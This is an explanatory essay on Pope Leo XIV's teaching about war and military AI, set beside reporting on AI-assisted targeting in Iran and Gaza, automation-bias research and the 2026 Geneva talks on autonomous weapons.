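Prospects of success are harder to judge because the Catechism does not define "success". The smaller army may have no chance of destroying the larger one, but it might hold the capital or make annexation so damaging to the invader that it settles for less. The defending government may therefore have serious prospects of success if its aim is to survive as an independent state, but probably not if its aim is total victory.

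Proportionality is the condition most likely to change as the war goes on. In the first week, fighting may save millions of people from occupation. Three years later, with the front barely moving and thousands dying each month for a few villages, the same government could be doing more harm than it prevents. If the invader has nuclear weapons, the risk of escalation counts too, so the criteria require more restraint from a victim whose attacker is more dangerous. There is no agreed way to weigh a small chance of catastrophe against the certain loss of a province.

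Throughout the war, the defenders may not bomb the invader's cities in revenge. They also may not go on to conquer the invader's territory, because the Council distinguished defending a people from subjugating another nation.

Leo's changes barely affect the invaded state, which may still fight within the limits it already had. They restrict the invader, which can no longer claim that an old grievance over the province makes the war just, and any ally that wants to attack first to prevent the next invasion.

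### Does disarming first invite attack?

All of that concerns a war that has begun, but governments buy most of their weapons in the hope of preventing one. Deterrence is the best argument Leo's critics have, and an old Latin maxim sums it up: *si vis pacem, para bellum* ("if you want peace, prepare for war"). An aggressor compares what it would gain from an attack with what it would lose, and the likely victim's weapons increase those losses. If the victim gives them up first, a frightened neighbour might relax, but a predatory one will see an opportunity.

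This is the working assumption of NATO and most defence ministries, and there is evidence for it. The nuclear powers have not fought a world war since 1945. People who hold this view often cite Ukraine, which gave up the Soviet nuclear warheads on its soil in the 1990s in return for assurances from Russia and other countries. Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. It would be hard to argue that Ukraine's weapons provoked those invasions, but neither case is conclusive. We can't know whether the Cold War would have become a world war without nuclear weapons, and because Moscow had kept operational control of the warheads in Ukraine, it's doubtful that Kyiv could have used them.

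Catholic leaders, including a pope, have held this view too. In 1982 John Paul II told the United Nations that deterrence based on balance could still be morally acceptable as a step towards disarmament. The American bishops accepted deterrence a year later under strict conditions. The French bishops, in *Gagner la paix* (1983), defended nuclear deterrence more strongly, partly because they thought a country without it would be open to blackmail.

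The popes have since changed their position on nuclear weapons. Francis said at Hiroshima in 2019 that possessing them is immoral, as is using them, and repeated this in a message published by the Vatican (2023). Leo XIV writes that deterrence, above all nuclear deterrence, rests on fear and domination instead of law and trust, and quotes John XXIII's warning that the catastrophe could start by chance. The philosopher of law Tommaso Greco, who helped present the peace message, added that rearmament is a search for a balance that no one can ever find, because the amount of weaponry each side considers enough depends on what the other has. He also denied that choosing peace means abandoning victims of injustice, according to the Holy See Press Office.

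The point about accidents is strong. Deterrence has to work every time, for as long as the weapons exist, and a single nuclear failure could kill more people than all the wars it had prevented. Someone can accept every claim about its past success and still think it's too risky to rely on for the next two centuries. John XXIII insisted on simultaneous cuts and never asked anyone to disarm alone, which also answers the crudest form of the objection.

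The reply works much less well for ordinary weapons such as air defence batteries, which can't end civilisation by mistake. A right to self-defence also means little to a country without weapons, because it can't wait until it is invaded to start building an army. If armed defence is permissible, then so is preparing for it, and preparation deters whether or not anyone intends it to. Leo criticises the global rise in military spending but doesn't say how a government could tell which spending is legitimate. The Church does have a rule for this, set out in the *Compendium of the Social Doctrine of the Church* (2004), that a state may possess only the arms necessary for its legitimate defence. Leo did not use that rule in the peace message, though it would have made his position much clearer.

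Trust also requires a willing partner. The argument of *Pacem in terris* applies to two governments that arm because they fear each other, and in that case it is probably right that weapons alone will never settle the matter. It offers little help against a ruler who isn't afraid and simply wants territory. For that case, Catholic teaching still relies on John Paul II's message of 2000, which Winright quotes against a pacifist reading of Leo. John Paul wrote that when a population is about to be overrun and everything else has failed, it is "legitimate and even obligatory to take concrete measures to disarm the aggressor", by which he meant the use of force.

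## What did Leo XIV say about AI in war, and on what teaching does it rest?

In his address to the plenary, Leo XIV named the militarization of AI as a threat to peace but gave no argument for this. The argument is in *Magnifica humanitas*, his encyclical of May 2026, which says that deciding to kill someone takes a conscience, which a machine doesn't have, so nobody may leave that decision to a machine. Vatican diplomats had been making a similar case since 2014. The argument works well against a weapon that picks out people on its own, but it is harder to apply to software that suggests targets to an officer, and Leo only partly extends it to such software.

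### The paragraph on AI

Leo XIV said that technological advances threaten peace by favouring the militarization of AI and entrusting machines with more and more decisions about life and death. He said this in the first of the paragraph's five sentences, the only one about AI.

That sentence makes two factual claims. One is that technical progress favours the military use of AI. Few people would dispute this, since cameras, chips and software developed for civilian products also work in drones. But Leo's sentence leaves out the governments that order the weapons and the companies that sell them.

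The other claim, that people are leaving more and more of these decisions to machines, is harder to check because "decision" can mean several things. In one sense, a drone makes a decision when it finds and attacks a vehicle without further orders. A program that ranks suspected fighters for an officer's approval makes the decision only if the officer doesn't really choose. Leo didn't specify which he meant, and the evidence for the two is quite different.

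The moral claim is mostly implicit. Leo assumed that people ought to make these decisions. He didn't ask for a ban or tell armies what to do instead.

He then said that such challenges call for "integral disarmament", which governments can't achieve through agreements or arms cuts alone. He repeated John XXIII's prediction that the arms race won't stop without such disarmament. He had also urged governments towards a treaty on AI weapons four weeks earlier, in the same hall.

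In the last sentence, an exhortation, Leo said that religions have an essential role, which includes warning against the growing temptation to turn even thoughts and words into weapons. He adapted this from his peace message for 2026, changing one word for the plenary, from *tentativo* (attempt) to *tentazione* (temptation). The newer version is milder, because an attempt is something people are already making.

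### Leaders who hand over the decision

Leo cited the peace message, rather than the encyclical, for his sentence on machines. The encyclical is later and carries more authority, and he had quoted it a few lines earlier. He may have preferred the message because the plenary's theme came from it.

The passage on AI in *La pace sia con tutti voi* (Leo XIV, 2025, Italian original) follows a quotation from *Gaudium et spes*. In that 1965 text, the bishops warned that modern war gives those with the newest scientific weapons an occasion to commit terrible crimes, and can push people step by step towards the most atrocious decisions. They begged rulers and commanders to remember their enormous responsibility.

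Leo argues that as political and military leaders increasingly "delegate" decisions about human life and death to AI, they shed responsibility for the outcome. He calls this an unprecedented and destructive spiral that damages the legal and philosophical humanism every civilisation depends on. He doesn't explain why the damage goes so deep, but presumably it is because both law and morality rest on the assumption that someone can be asked to justify every deliberate killing.

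The quotation marks around "delegate" are Leo's own. A general can delegate to a colonel because the colonel, unlike a machine, can object, refuse and later stand trial. So it is unclear whether Leo thinks leaders stop being responsible when they hand decisions to machines or only behave as if they had. It has to be the second, and I think most Catholic moralists would agree, since a general can't get rid of guilt by using software. The danger is then that killing becomes easier to order and harder to prosecute. Leo offers no evidence for this claim about how people behave, though it is easy to believe of officials who already blame procedures for much smaller things.

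He also writes that huge concentrations of private economic and financial interests are pushing states in this direction, but he doesn't identify any company or country. He says denouncing these interests won't be enough unless people's consciences and critical thinking also wake up. This last point is the closest link between the warning about AI and the plenary's subject, education.

### *Magnifica humanitas*

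Leo XIV signed his first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the condition of industrial workers. He spoke at the new encyclical's presentation ten days later in the Vatican's New Synod Hall, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). Gulf Today's *No AI algorithm can make war morally acceptable, says Pope Leo* (2026) reports that AI experts joined him, including a co-founder of the company Anthropic.

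*Magnifica humanitas* (Vatican, 2026) is about safeguarding the human person in the time of AI, and most of its 245 numbered paragraphs aren't about war. Leo first sets out the principles of Catholic social teaching, such as human dignity and the common good. The third chapter (90–130) covers AI itself and the power of those who control it, and the fourth (131–181) covers truth, work and freedom. Leo discusses war in the fifth (182–228), where the section "Weapons and artificial intelligence" has four paragraphs (197–200).

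In paragraph 183, Leo grants that AI can improve defence and the protection of civilians. He adds that it can make force easier to use, shield people from responsibility and reduce the enemy to a statistic.

In 197 he connects this to the old rule that armed force must be a last resort. Autonomous weapons make war more "feasible", he writes, and that works against the rule, probably because a government that risks few of its own soldiers meets less opposition at home and tries force sooner. But the same is true of cruise missiles and good armour, so this isn't really an objection to autonomy in particular. A weapon that needs fewer people can also make a legitimate defence possible for a small country that is invaded and has too few soldiers.

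Paragraph 198 contains the main prohibition: it is "not permissible to entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems". Leo then gives three criteria in 199 for judging military technology:

- **Responsibility.** It must be possible to identify and check the whole chain of people involved, and those who "design, train, authorize and employ" the technology must answer for their decisions.
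- **Time.** AI speeds up decisions, but speed must never be the supreme consideration when a decision in war can't be undone.
- **Civilians.** Target selection must not confuse combatants with non-combatants or ignore the effect on defenceless people.

In paragraph 200 he turns these into requirements. Investigators must be able to reconstruct how any system used in war reached its result. Lethal force must stay under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control". Countries also need a shared framework to slow the arms race and protect civilians.

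Leo XIV rules out leaving lethal force to "opaque or automated processes", but the summary by the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops keeps only "automated". "Opaque" matters because it can cover a system that leaves the final decision to a human who cannot see why the system proposed a target.

Leo's third criterion is weaker where it objects to any technology that makes it easier to attack without seeing a human face. If seeing faces restrains people, some old weapons are worse by this standard than some new ones, because an artillery crew may never see the people it kills, while a drone pilot may watch the same man for days before firing.

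### What "disarming" AI means

The best-known phrase in the encyclical is Leo's call to disarm AI. In paragraph 110 he explains that this means freeing it from a mentality of "armed" competition, which he finds in business and the contest for knowledge as well as in the military. He wants to break the assumption that technical power gives its owners a right to govern, and to open the technology to public debate. The call is therefore not mainly about weapons, and it could apply to an AI company with no military customers.

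At the presentation, Leo explained why he had chosen such a strong word. The Pontifical Mission Societies' *Pope Leo Issues 'Magnifica humanitas' Urging the Disarmament of AI* reports that he had heard "very troubling voices" about autonomous weapons and about algorithms that deny people healthcare, jobs or security based on prejudiced data. He thought the moment called for words that could awaken consciences.

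By October, Leo XIV was using the word "disarm" more narrowly. In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, Leo XIV (2026) told a meeting organised by the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics body, that humans must always control decisions about life, freedom and the use of force, and that AI must be disarmed for this reason. He encouraged the states due to meet in Geneva in November to take concrete steps towards banning lethal autonomous weapons. He did not ask for such a ban in the encyclical's four paragraphs on weapons.

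*Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) quotes that speech in English as requiring human "oversight", where the English encyclical has "control". The Italian word in the speech, *controllo*, can mean either checking something or being in command of it. Someone can oversee a weapon without being able to stop it, so anyone drafting a treaty would have to choose between the two meanings.

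### What Francis and the diplomats had already said

Nearly all of this predates Leo. The Holy See, the name under which the Vatican conducts diplomacy, is a party to the UN convention that restricts certain conventional weapons. Its delegation called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons in May 2014, at the members' first meeting on the subject. Archbishop Silvano Tomasi argued there that decisions over life and death require compassion and insight. He admitted that people in battle often fail to show either, but argued that nobody can program these qualities into a machine.

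In a later statement reported by Catholic Review, the Holy See's mission to the UN said that morality, spiritual values, experience and "soldierly virtues" forbid some conduct that the law of war doesn't explicitly prohibit. The mention of soldiers' virtues is shrewd because soldiers have their own traditions about when to hold fire, and an officer with no interest in papal teaching may still dislike the idea of a weapon without them.

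On 14 June 2024, Francis asked the G7 leaders at their summit in Italy to reconsider the development of lethal autonomous weapons and eventually ban their use. He told them, "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) quotes this sentence alongside Leo's rule on human control.

Francis also distinguished choosing from deciding in that speech, and Leo's argument could use the distinction. He said that a machine can choose, by picking one of several options using fixed criteria or statistics, but that only a human being can decide, which takes wisdom and a readiness to weigh things that no criterion captures. By this account, a targeting system does make a choice, and the wrong is in letting that choice replace a decision.

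The most detailed text before the encyclical was *Antiqua et nova* (Vatican, 2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence from the dicasteries for doctrine and for culture and education. The passage quoted in Aleteia's *AI weapons should never be used in war says Vatican* (2026) repeats Francis's worry that operating weapons from far away had weakened people's sense of the devastation and of their own responsibility. The note singles out lethal autonomous weapons, which can identify and strike targets without direct human intervention. It doesn't condemn every military use of AI, so Aleteia's headline is too broad.

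Leo cites the note twice in paragraph 197, for the point about last resort and for the demand for strict ethical limits. He mainly added the authority of an encyclical.

### The theme for 2027

Leo has continued to raise the subject. In August 2026, he warned the International Institute of Administrative Sciences, an association of public administration experts, against entrusting decisions about life to machines, according to Catholic Culture's *Pope applauds institute's attention to AI*.

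That month the Vatican also announced the theme of his World Day of Peace message for 1 January 2027, which ICN's *60th World Day of Peace theme* gives as "Disarming Technology, Serving Peace: Politics as Preventive Responsibility". *Vatican announces 'disarming technology' will be theme of next World Day* (Mares, 2026) reports that the message will focus on the moral responsibility of political leaders. In the announcement, the Vatican also warned against handing military decisions to AI and appealed for shared international agreements, according to Kathpress' *Leo XIV. mahnt politische Verantwortung im KI-Zeitalter an*.

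The Vatican had apparently not published the message by early December, but it did not publish the previous one until 18 December. The phrase "preventive responsibility" suggests that Leo will develop his complaint about leaders who delegate, and will argue that they must answer for a system before they deploy it as well as after it kills someone.

### The argument from conscience

Leo spreads his case over several paragraphs of *Magnifica humanitas*. Put together, it runs like this:

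1. Deciding to kill a person is a moral judgment, and calculation can't replace it (198).
2. Moral judgment involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognising the other as a person (198).
3. AI systems have no conscience. They don't judge good and evil, grasp what a situation ultimately means or bear responsibility for consequences (99).
4. Nobody may hand a moral judgment to something that can't make one.
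5. So nobody may entrust a lethal decision to an AI system (198).

The fourth step is missing from the encyclical, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

Some readers will reject the third premise. Leo writes in paragraph 98 that even the designers of AI have only a limited understanding of how it works, yet in paragraph 99 he is certain that it understands nothing. The two claims are compatible if, as Catholics believe, conscience belongs to persons and engineering cannot produce a person. Someone who thinks that having a mind depends on how a system functions would want evidence that AI understands nothing. The argument probably needs only a weaker premise, that nobody has good grounds for trusting the moral judgment of today's machines with a human life.

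Leo objects on principle, so better accuracy doesn't answer his argument. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines could come to respect the laws of war more reliably than soldiers do, because they feel no fear, anger or desire for revenge. Leo replies in 198 that consistency isn't moral judgment. That is true, but if an autonomous weapon killed half as many bystanders as a frightened soldier would, refusing to use it would lead to more deaths. Leo doesn't say whether he would accept those deaths.

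A landmine is a useful test of the fourth step. It kills whoever steps on it, which seems wrong because no one judged whether that person should die at that moment. The Holy See joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, so its position is at least consistent. The example also shows that the argument doesn't depend on how intelligent a machine is, since a very simple weapon can be wrong for the same reason.

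Leo separately argues that someone must answer for it when a system kills the wrong people. The designer, the trainer and the officer may each blame the machine, so he wants records that allow investigators to reconstruct each decision. In October he opposed giving AI systems legal personhood for a related reason, saying it could leave victims facing a faceless entity.

Non-believers can accept this second argument more easily, but it is also easier to answer. A state could pass a law making the commander answerable for everything an autonomous weapon does, much as some legal systems hold the owner of a dangerous animal liable for any injury it causes. If courts enforced that law, someone would always be accountable, and only the argument from conscience would remain against such weapons.

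### A commander who sets the rules

Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that the machine never really decides. A ship's captain who switches on a system that shoots down any incoming missile has already judged that such missiles should be destroyed, and the machine only recognises them. Armies routinely work by general rules. A commander who orders artillery fire on a trench hasn't considered each soldier in it either, and the Church has never taught that this alone makes the order wrong.

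This reply works for the ship because the targets are missiles, the danger lasts for minutes, and the captain knows what her rule covers. Leo's phrase "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" doesn't obviously apply to this case, since the system isn't choosing people to kill.

It works much less well when the targets are people and the weapon operates for days over a whole district. The commander may have judged that armed men there are legitimate targets. But she can't have judged the man who has since been wounded, or the one who has just thrown down his rifle, because neither event had happened when she set the rule. The law of war protects both men, and a soldier on the spot could see that their situation had changed. Leo uses his criterion of time against haste, but it is also relevant here because a judgment can be made too early.

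A further difficulty with modern AI is that "she has already judged" is true only if the commander knows the rule. Leo observes in 98 that developers "cultivate" current systems more than they build them. A system trained on thousands of images of combatants learns a way of telling combatants from others that nobody wrote down and that the commander can't inspect, so she hasn't chosen the rule even though she has chosen the purpose.

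The conclusion should therefore be that a person must make the judgment close enough to the attack, and with enough knowledge of how the weapon will behave, for it to be about the people the weapon will kill. The encyclical leaves a lot open, including how close to the attack that judgment must be.

### An officer who approves the list

The other reply comes from people who may agree with Leo about machines but doubt that requiring human approval helps. For example, an officer might use software that proposes forty targets a day. She sees a name, a location and a score for each, and has half a minute to decide. She can't tell how the software arrived at the score, and she has to explain rejections to a superior but not approvals, so after a month she approves nearly everything.

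A person with a conscience approved every strike, so no machine made the final decision and the argument's conclusion is strictly satisfied. But it's hard to see how she used her conscience. If an autonomous weapon is wrong because nobody judged the person it killed, this arrangement seems wrong for almost the same reason.

The army still has reason to keep the officer, because she can notice an absurd target or refuse to go on, and a court can question her afterwards. She also fits Leo's description of shedding responsibility better than any autonomous weapon does, because she can say that the computer chose.

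Under paragraphs 199 and 200 of the encyclical, she would need to be able to see why the software proposed a name and have enough time to check it. Her control would also have to be "effective", which it isn't if refusing is practically impossible. An army that met these requirements would strike fewer targets. Against a faster enemy, it could lose battles, and people it is defending could die. Leo accepts the loss of speed on principle, but he doesn't discuss what a country fighting for survival should do about it.

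His diplomatic request is narrower than his moral teaching. He urged the states meeting in Geneva to ban lethal autonomous weapons, but such a ban would probably leave the officer's software legal, because a human being still presses the button.

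## How much do machines already decide in war, and what rules exist?

By late 2026, software was proposing many of the targets in at least one major war, while people still formally approved the attacks. Weapons that pick out human targets with no further human action seem much rarer, and the evidence about them is poor. Leo XIV's claim that people entrust machines with more and more decisions about life and death is therefore well supported if it includes proposals that nobody has time to check, but only partly supported if it means machines that kill on their own. No treaty deals specifically with either kind of system, and the states that met in Geneva the week before the plenary could not agree to negotiate one.

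A decision-support system only proposes targets or actions to a human. An autonomous weapon needs no further human decision once someone has switched it on, so even a simple machine can be one. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the 1990s, circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. The much more sophisticated software the United States used in Iran in 2026 counts as decision support.

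### One strike, from sensor to missile

That software is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US military. The best public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. American officers might use the system, for example, to hunt a mobile missile launcher.

The strike starts with data from satellites, drones, radars and intercepted signals. In 2024 the version that US Central Command used in the Middle East drew on 179 sources. Human control at this stage means deciding where to look and knowing how old each piece of information is.

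Next, image-recognition models search the pictures and put a yellow box around anything that looks like a launcher. An analyst reviews the label. She has real control if she can check the label against something other than the same picture, but she mostly reviews what the software has marked. If the model overlooks a clinic next door, she sees no box around it.

Maven then proposes how to attack. It finds the aircraft and missiles within reach and ranks them by time, distance and fuel. The Decoder, a technology news site, cites a Guardian report that the system also recommends weapons and uses automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. Control here should mean asking whether to attack at all, but a ranked list of ways to hit the launcher more or less presupposes an attack.

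An officer can order the strike in the same program. His approval counts as a human decision whether it follows an hour with a lawyer and fresh photographs or is just a click.

People may still have some control after launch, because a cruise missile can take an hour to arrive and some newer ones can be redirected in flight. This only helps if somebody is still watching the target.

### The American campaign in Iran

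CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS says this was ten times what was possible before the system existed. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Israel may also have used Maven. Five people familiar with the matter said that both militaries were running operations with it, according to a Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

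A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but officers could have had longer to review each one, since many teams work at once and planners had presumably prepared much of the list before the war. Still, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, as saying that operators' time to review targets is "exceedingly small". Feldstein is an informed outsider, though, and the Pentagon has published no review times.

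Maven also includes a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. CSIS says that Anthropic's model Claude has filled this role, and that such models let analysts ask questions in ordinary language, find patterns in thousands of detections and develop possible courses of action. The Decoder cites a Washington Post report that the combined system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Neither account separates what Claude contributed from what the rest of Maven did. News outlets have reported that US forces also used Claude, through a Palantir system, when they captured Venezuela's president Nicolás Maduro in early 2026.

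Anthropic refused to permit the Pentagon "any lawful use" of Claude and wanted to keep its restrictions on fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court. The restriction on autonomous weapons had evidently not prevented Claude's use in Maven, where a person still gives the order.

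The military tells its critics that people remain in charge. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Klare also quotes him saying that AI tools help leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Al-Monitor (2026) reported in April that the Pentagon and Palantir had declined to comment on how well Maven had performed. Cooper is probably right about who decides, but most of the criticism is about how much that person can know.

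### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 teachers dead, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. Erfan's newsletter is openly partisan, but the details are specific. Satellite images showed walls separating the school from the base by 2017, and playground markings by 2018. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and logged them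 in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. The Decoder also reports the missed note, citing the Los Angeles Times.

So the sensors had done their job years earlier. The correction got lost before anyone drew up the target list.

Reports citing officials differ on how much AI contributed to the strike. Klare reports that in March, officials blamed human error and told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* took the same view, and added that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. Officials later told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI was among the causes, along with old intelligence and staff cuts. Some Central Command personnel had reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated information, but it didn't.

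CNN's sources, cited by The New Arab, said instead that the Pentagon's targeting platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, but people ignored them for "expediency". Both accounts could be right if the alerts concerned old data in general and nothing singled out this building. Palantir told Bloomberg that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target. As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

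The mistake probably came from how the humans and the AI worked together, rather than from either alone. Fast software let commanders set a pace at which nobody compared old photographs with new ones. The Pentagon had also cut the people most likely to insist on that check. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the Trump administration ended its civilian harm programme in 2025, and Erfan says that Central Command's team for this work had shrunk from ten people to one. The military might well have spared the school if it had used the same software with enough analysts.

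Human reviewers approved the strike at Minab, apparently because they relied on the same wrong entry as the system. A rule that only requires a human decision would not have prevented the strike.

### Gaza

The best-known account of AI targeting in Gaza is an April 2024 report by Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender, which scored people by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. In the first weeks of the war, it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly checking that the person was a man. The officers believed the system was wrong in about one case in ten. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, though the army did not attack everyone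 on the list.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. Its account therefore differs most from the officers' account on what the analyst does, which outsiders can't inspect. The officers were anonymous, but there were six of them and they described their own work in some detail, so the army's general description of its procedures isn't really a rebuttal.

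*Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes AI as integral to modernising targeting in China, Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom as well as the United States.

### Drones that finish the flight themselves

Ukraine's drones come closer to autonomy. A pilot steers a small attack drone by radio, but the enemy jams the signal, often just as the drone nears its target. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and software tracks it and steers the drone into it without the radio link. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in March 2025 that this could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%.

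The pilot has chosen the target, so the drone is not a fully autonomous weapon. Once the link is gone, she can't call it off, but a gunner can't call back a shell either. The case is harder if the vehicle passes behind trees and the software then locks on to a similar one, because the machine has picked the target, although nobody meant it to.

Having software find the targets from the start is a bigger step, and at least one manufacturer doubts the technology is ready. A developer at the Ukrainian company Aero Center told Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (as carried by Air Force Times), that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. Companies that sell drones usually have reason to exaggerate what their products can do, so his doubts deserve some weight.

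Claims that drones have already hunted people without human control are usually based on events in Libya. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces there had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that any had killed someone in that mode, and the manufacturer said an operator has to be involved. Other cases may have gone undetected, because wreckage rarely shows whether a pilot was still in control at the end.

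### How readily people defer to a machine

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion over other evidence. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Volunteers watched gauges in a simulated flight, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. Those with the aid caught 59% of the problems it missed, while those with only the gauges caught 97% of the same problems. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, its users usually followed the recommendation.

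Colin Holbrook and colleagues used a task closer to war in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). They first showed participants pictures of civilian victims so that they would take the task seriously. Participants then briefly saw images of enemies and civilians, identified one as enemy or civilian, and heard a robot's opinion before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed, participants changed their minds more than half the time, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance.

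Training might reduce overreliance on AI. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People who knew a little about AI relied on it too much, and those with more knowledge and experience did so less.

None of these volunteers were officers choosing real targets. Officers are trained and know that lives are at stake, which should make them more careful, but they may also be tired and behind schedule, with a commander waiting for the list. The experiments don't show how often real targeting teams defer to the machine, but they give reason to doubt that adding a person to the process adds an independent check.

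### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, covers every attack, whatever software helped to plan it. Its main rules for attacks are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians. They must not attack if they expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. They must do everything feasible to verify a target, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. If in doubt, they must presume that a school is civilian. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the Protocol, but most of these rules also bind them as customary law.

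Orenstein (2026), in *When Intelligence Fails*, applies this law to Minab and concludes that it demands learning and reform to prevent another such failure. The law does not make every mistaken strike a crime, since a commander has to act on the information reasonably available. Much therefore depends on what counts as "feasible". The planners may not have had time to check each site again on the morning of 28 February, but they chose the schedule and could have examined old satellite pictures of Minab just as easily a week earlier.

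The law is much less specific about machines themselves. It doesn't specify how well a commander must understand a system or how long a weapon may operate alone. The Protocol requires states to review new weapons for legality, but a state can argue that software isn't a weapon if it only proposes targets. The Pentagon's directive, as revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but "appropriate" can be interpreted broadly.

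Most governments say they want stricter rules. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. A second passed a year later by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, and a third in December 2025 by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United States voted against the third. These resolutions are not binding.

### What Geneva decided

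Negotiations that might produce binding rules take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and five protocols on particular weapons. Leo had urged its Seventh Review Conference, which opened on 16 November 2026, to move towards a ban. Campaigners at Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a legally binding instrument by the conference's midpoint (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

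The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was cut back. The original proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the text offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, it still referred to negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and ninety minutes later they were gone.

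The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group will keep drafting until 2028, and whether the result should be legally binding depends on what the group recommends, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) also reports that there was no mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

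Løvold favours a treaty, and some of his account comes from closed meetings and corridor conversations. He blames both Washington and Moscow, although most of the last-minute objections he describes were Russian. The United States has long held that existing humanitarian law is adequate. The outcome gives both countries a veto at every later stage, and Løvold thinks states that want a treaty will now have to pursue it elsewhere. Governments did that without the major powers for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008.

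### What Trump and Xi are said to have agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed military AI in Shenzhen during the week of the Geneva conference. On 20 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved" in military decisions made with AI. He called AI "SI", for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries the Reuters report.

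Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contains this agreement. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". This is compatible with what Bessent said but doesn't mention the military. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

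Bessent's wording also varied. He first spoke of "any" military decision, then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major operation should start without a human being involved. The last version would restrict very little. Trump personally ordered the attack on Iran, so the whole campaign would comply, including the strike on Minab. A single drone that chose its own target might also comply, if its use did not count as a major operation.

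An earlier agreement, between Joe Biden and Xi in November 2024, was narrower but firmer. It affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put this in a written statement, according to Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). The United States and China also agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In a crisis, that channel could be more useful than a general promise, because officials could use it to ask whether an attack was deliberate.

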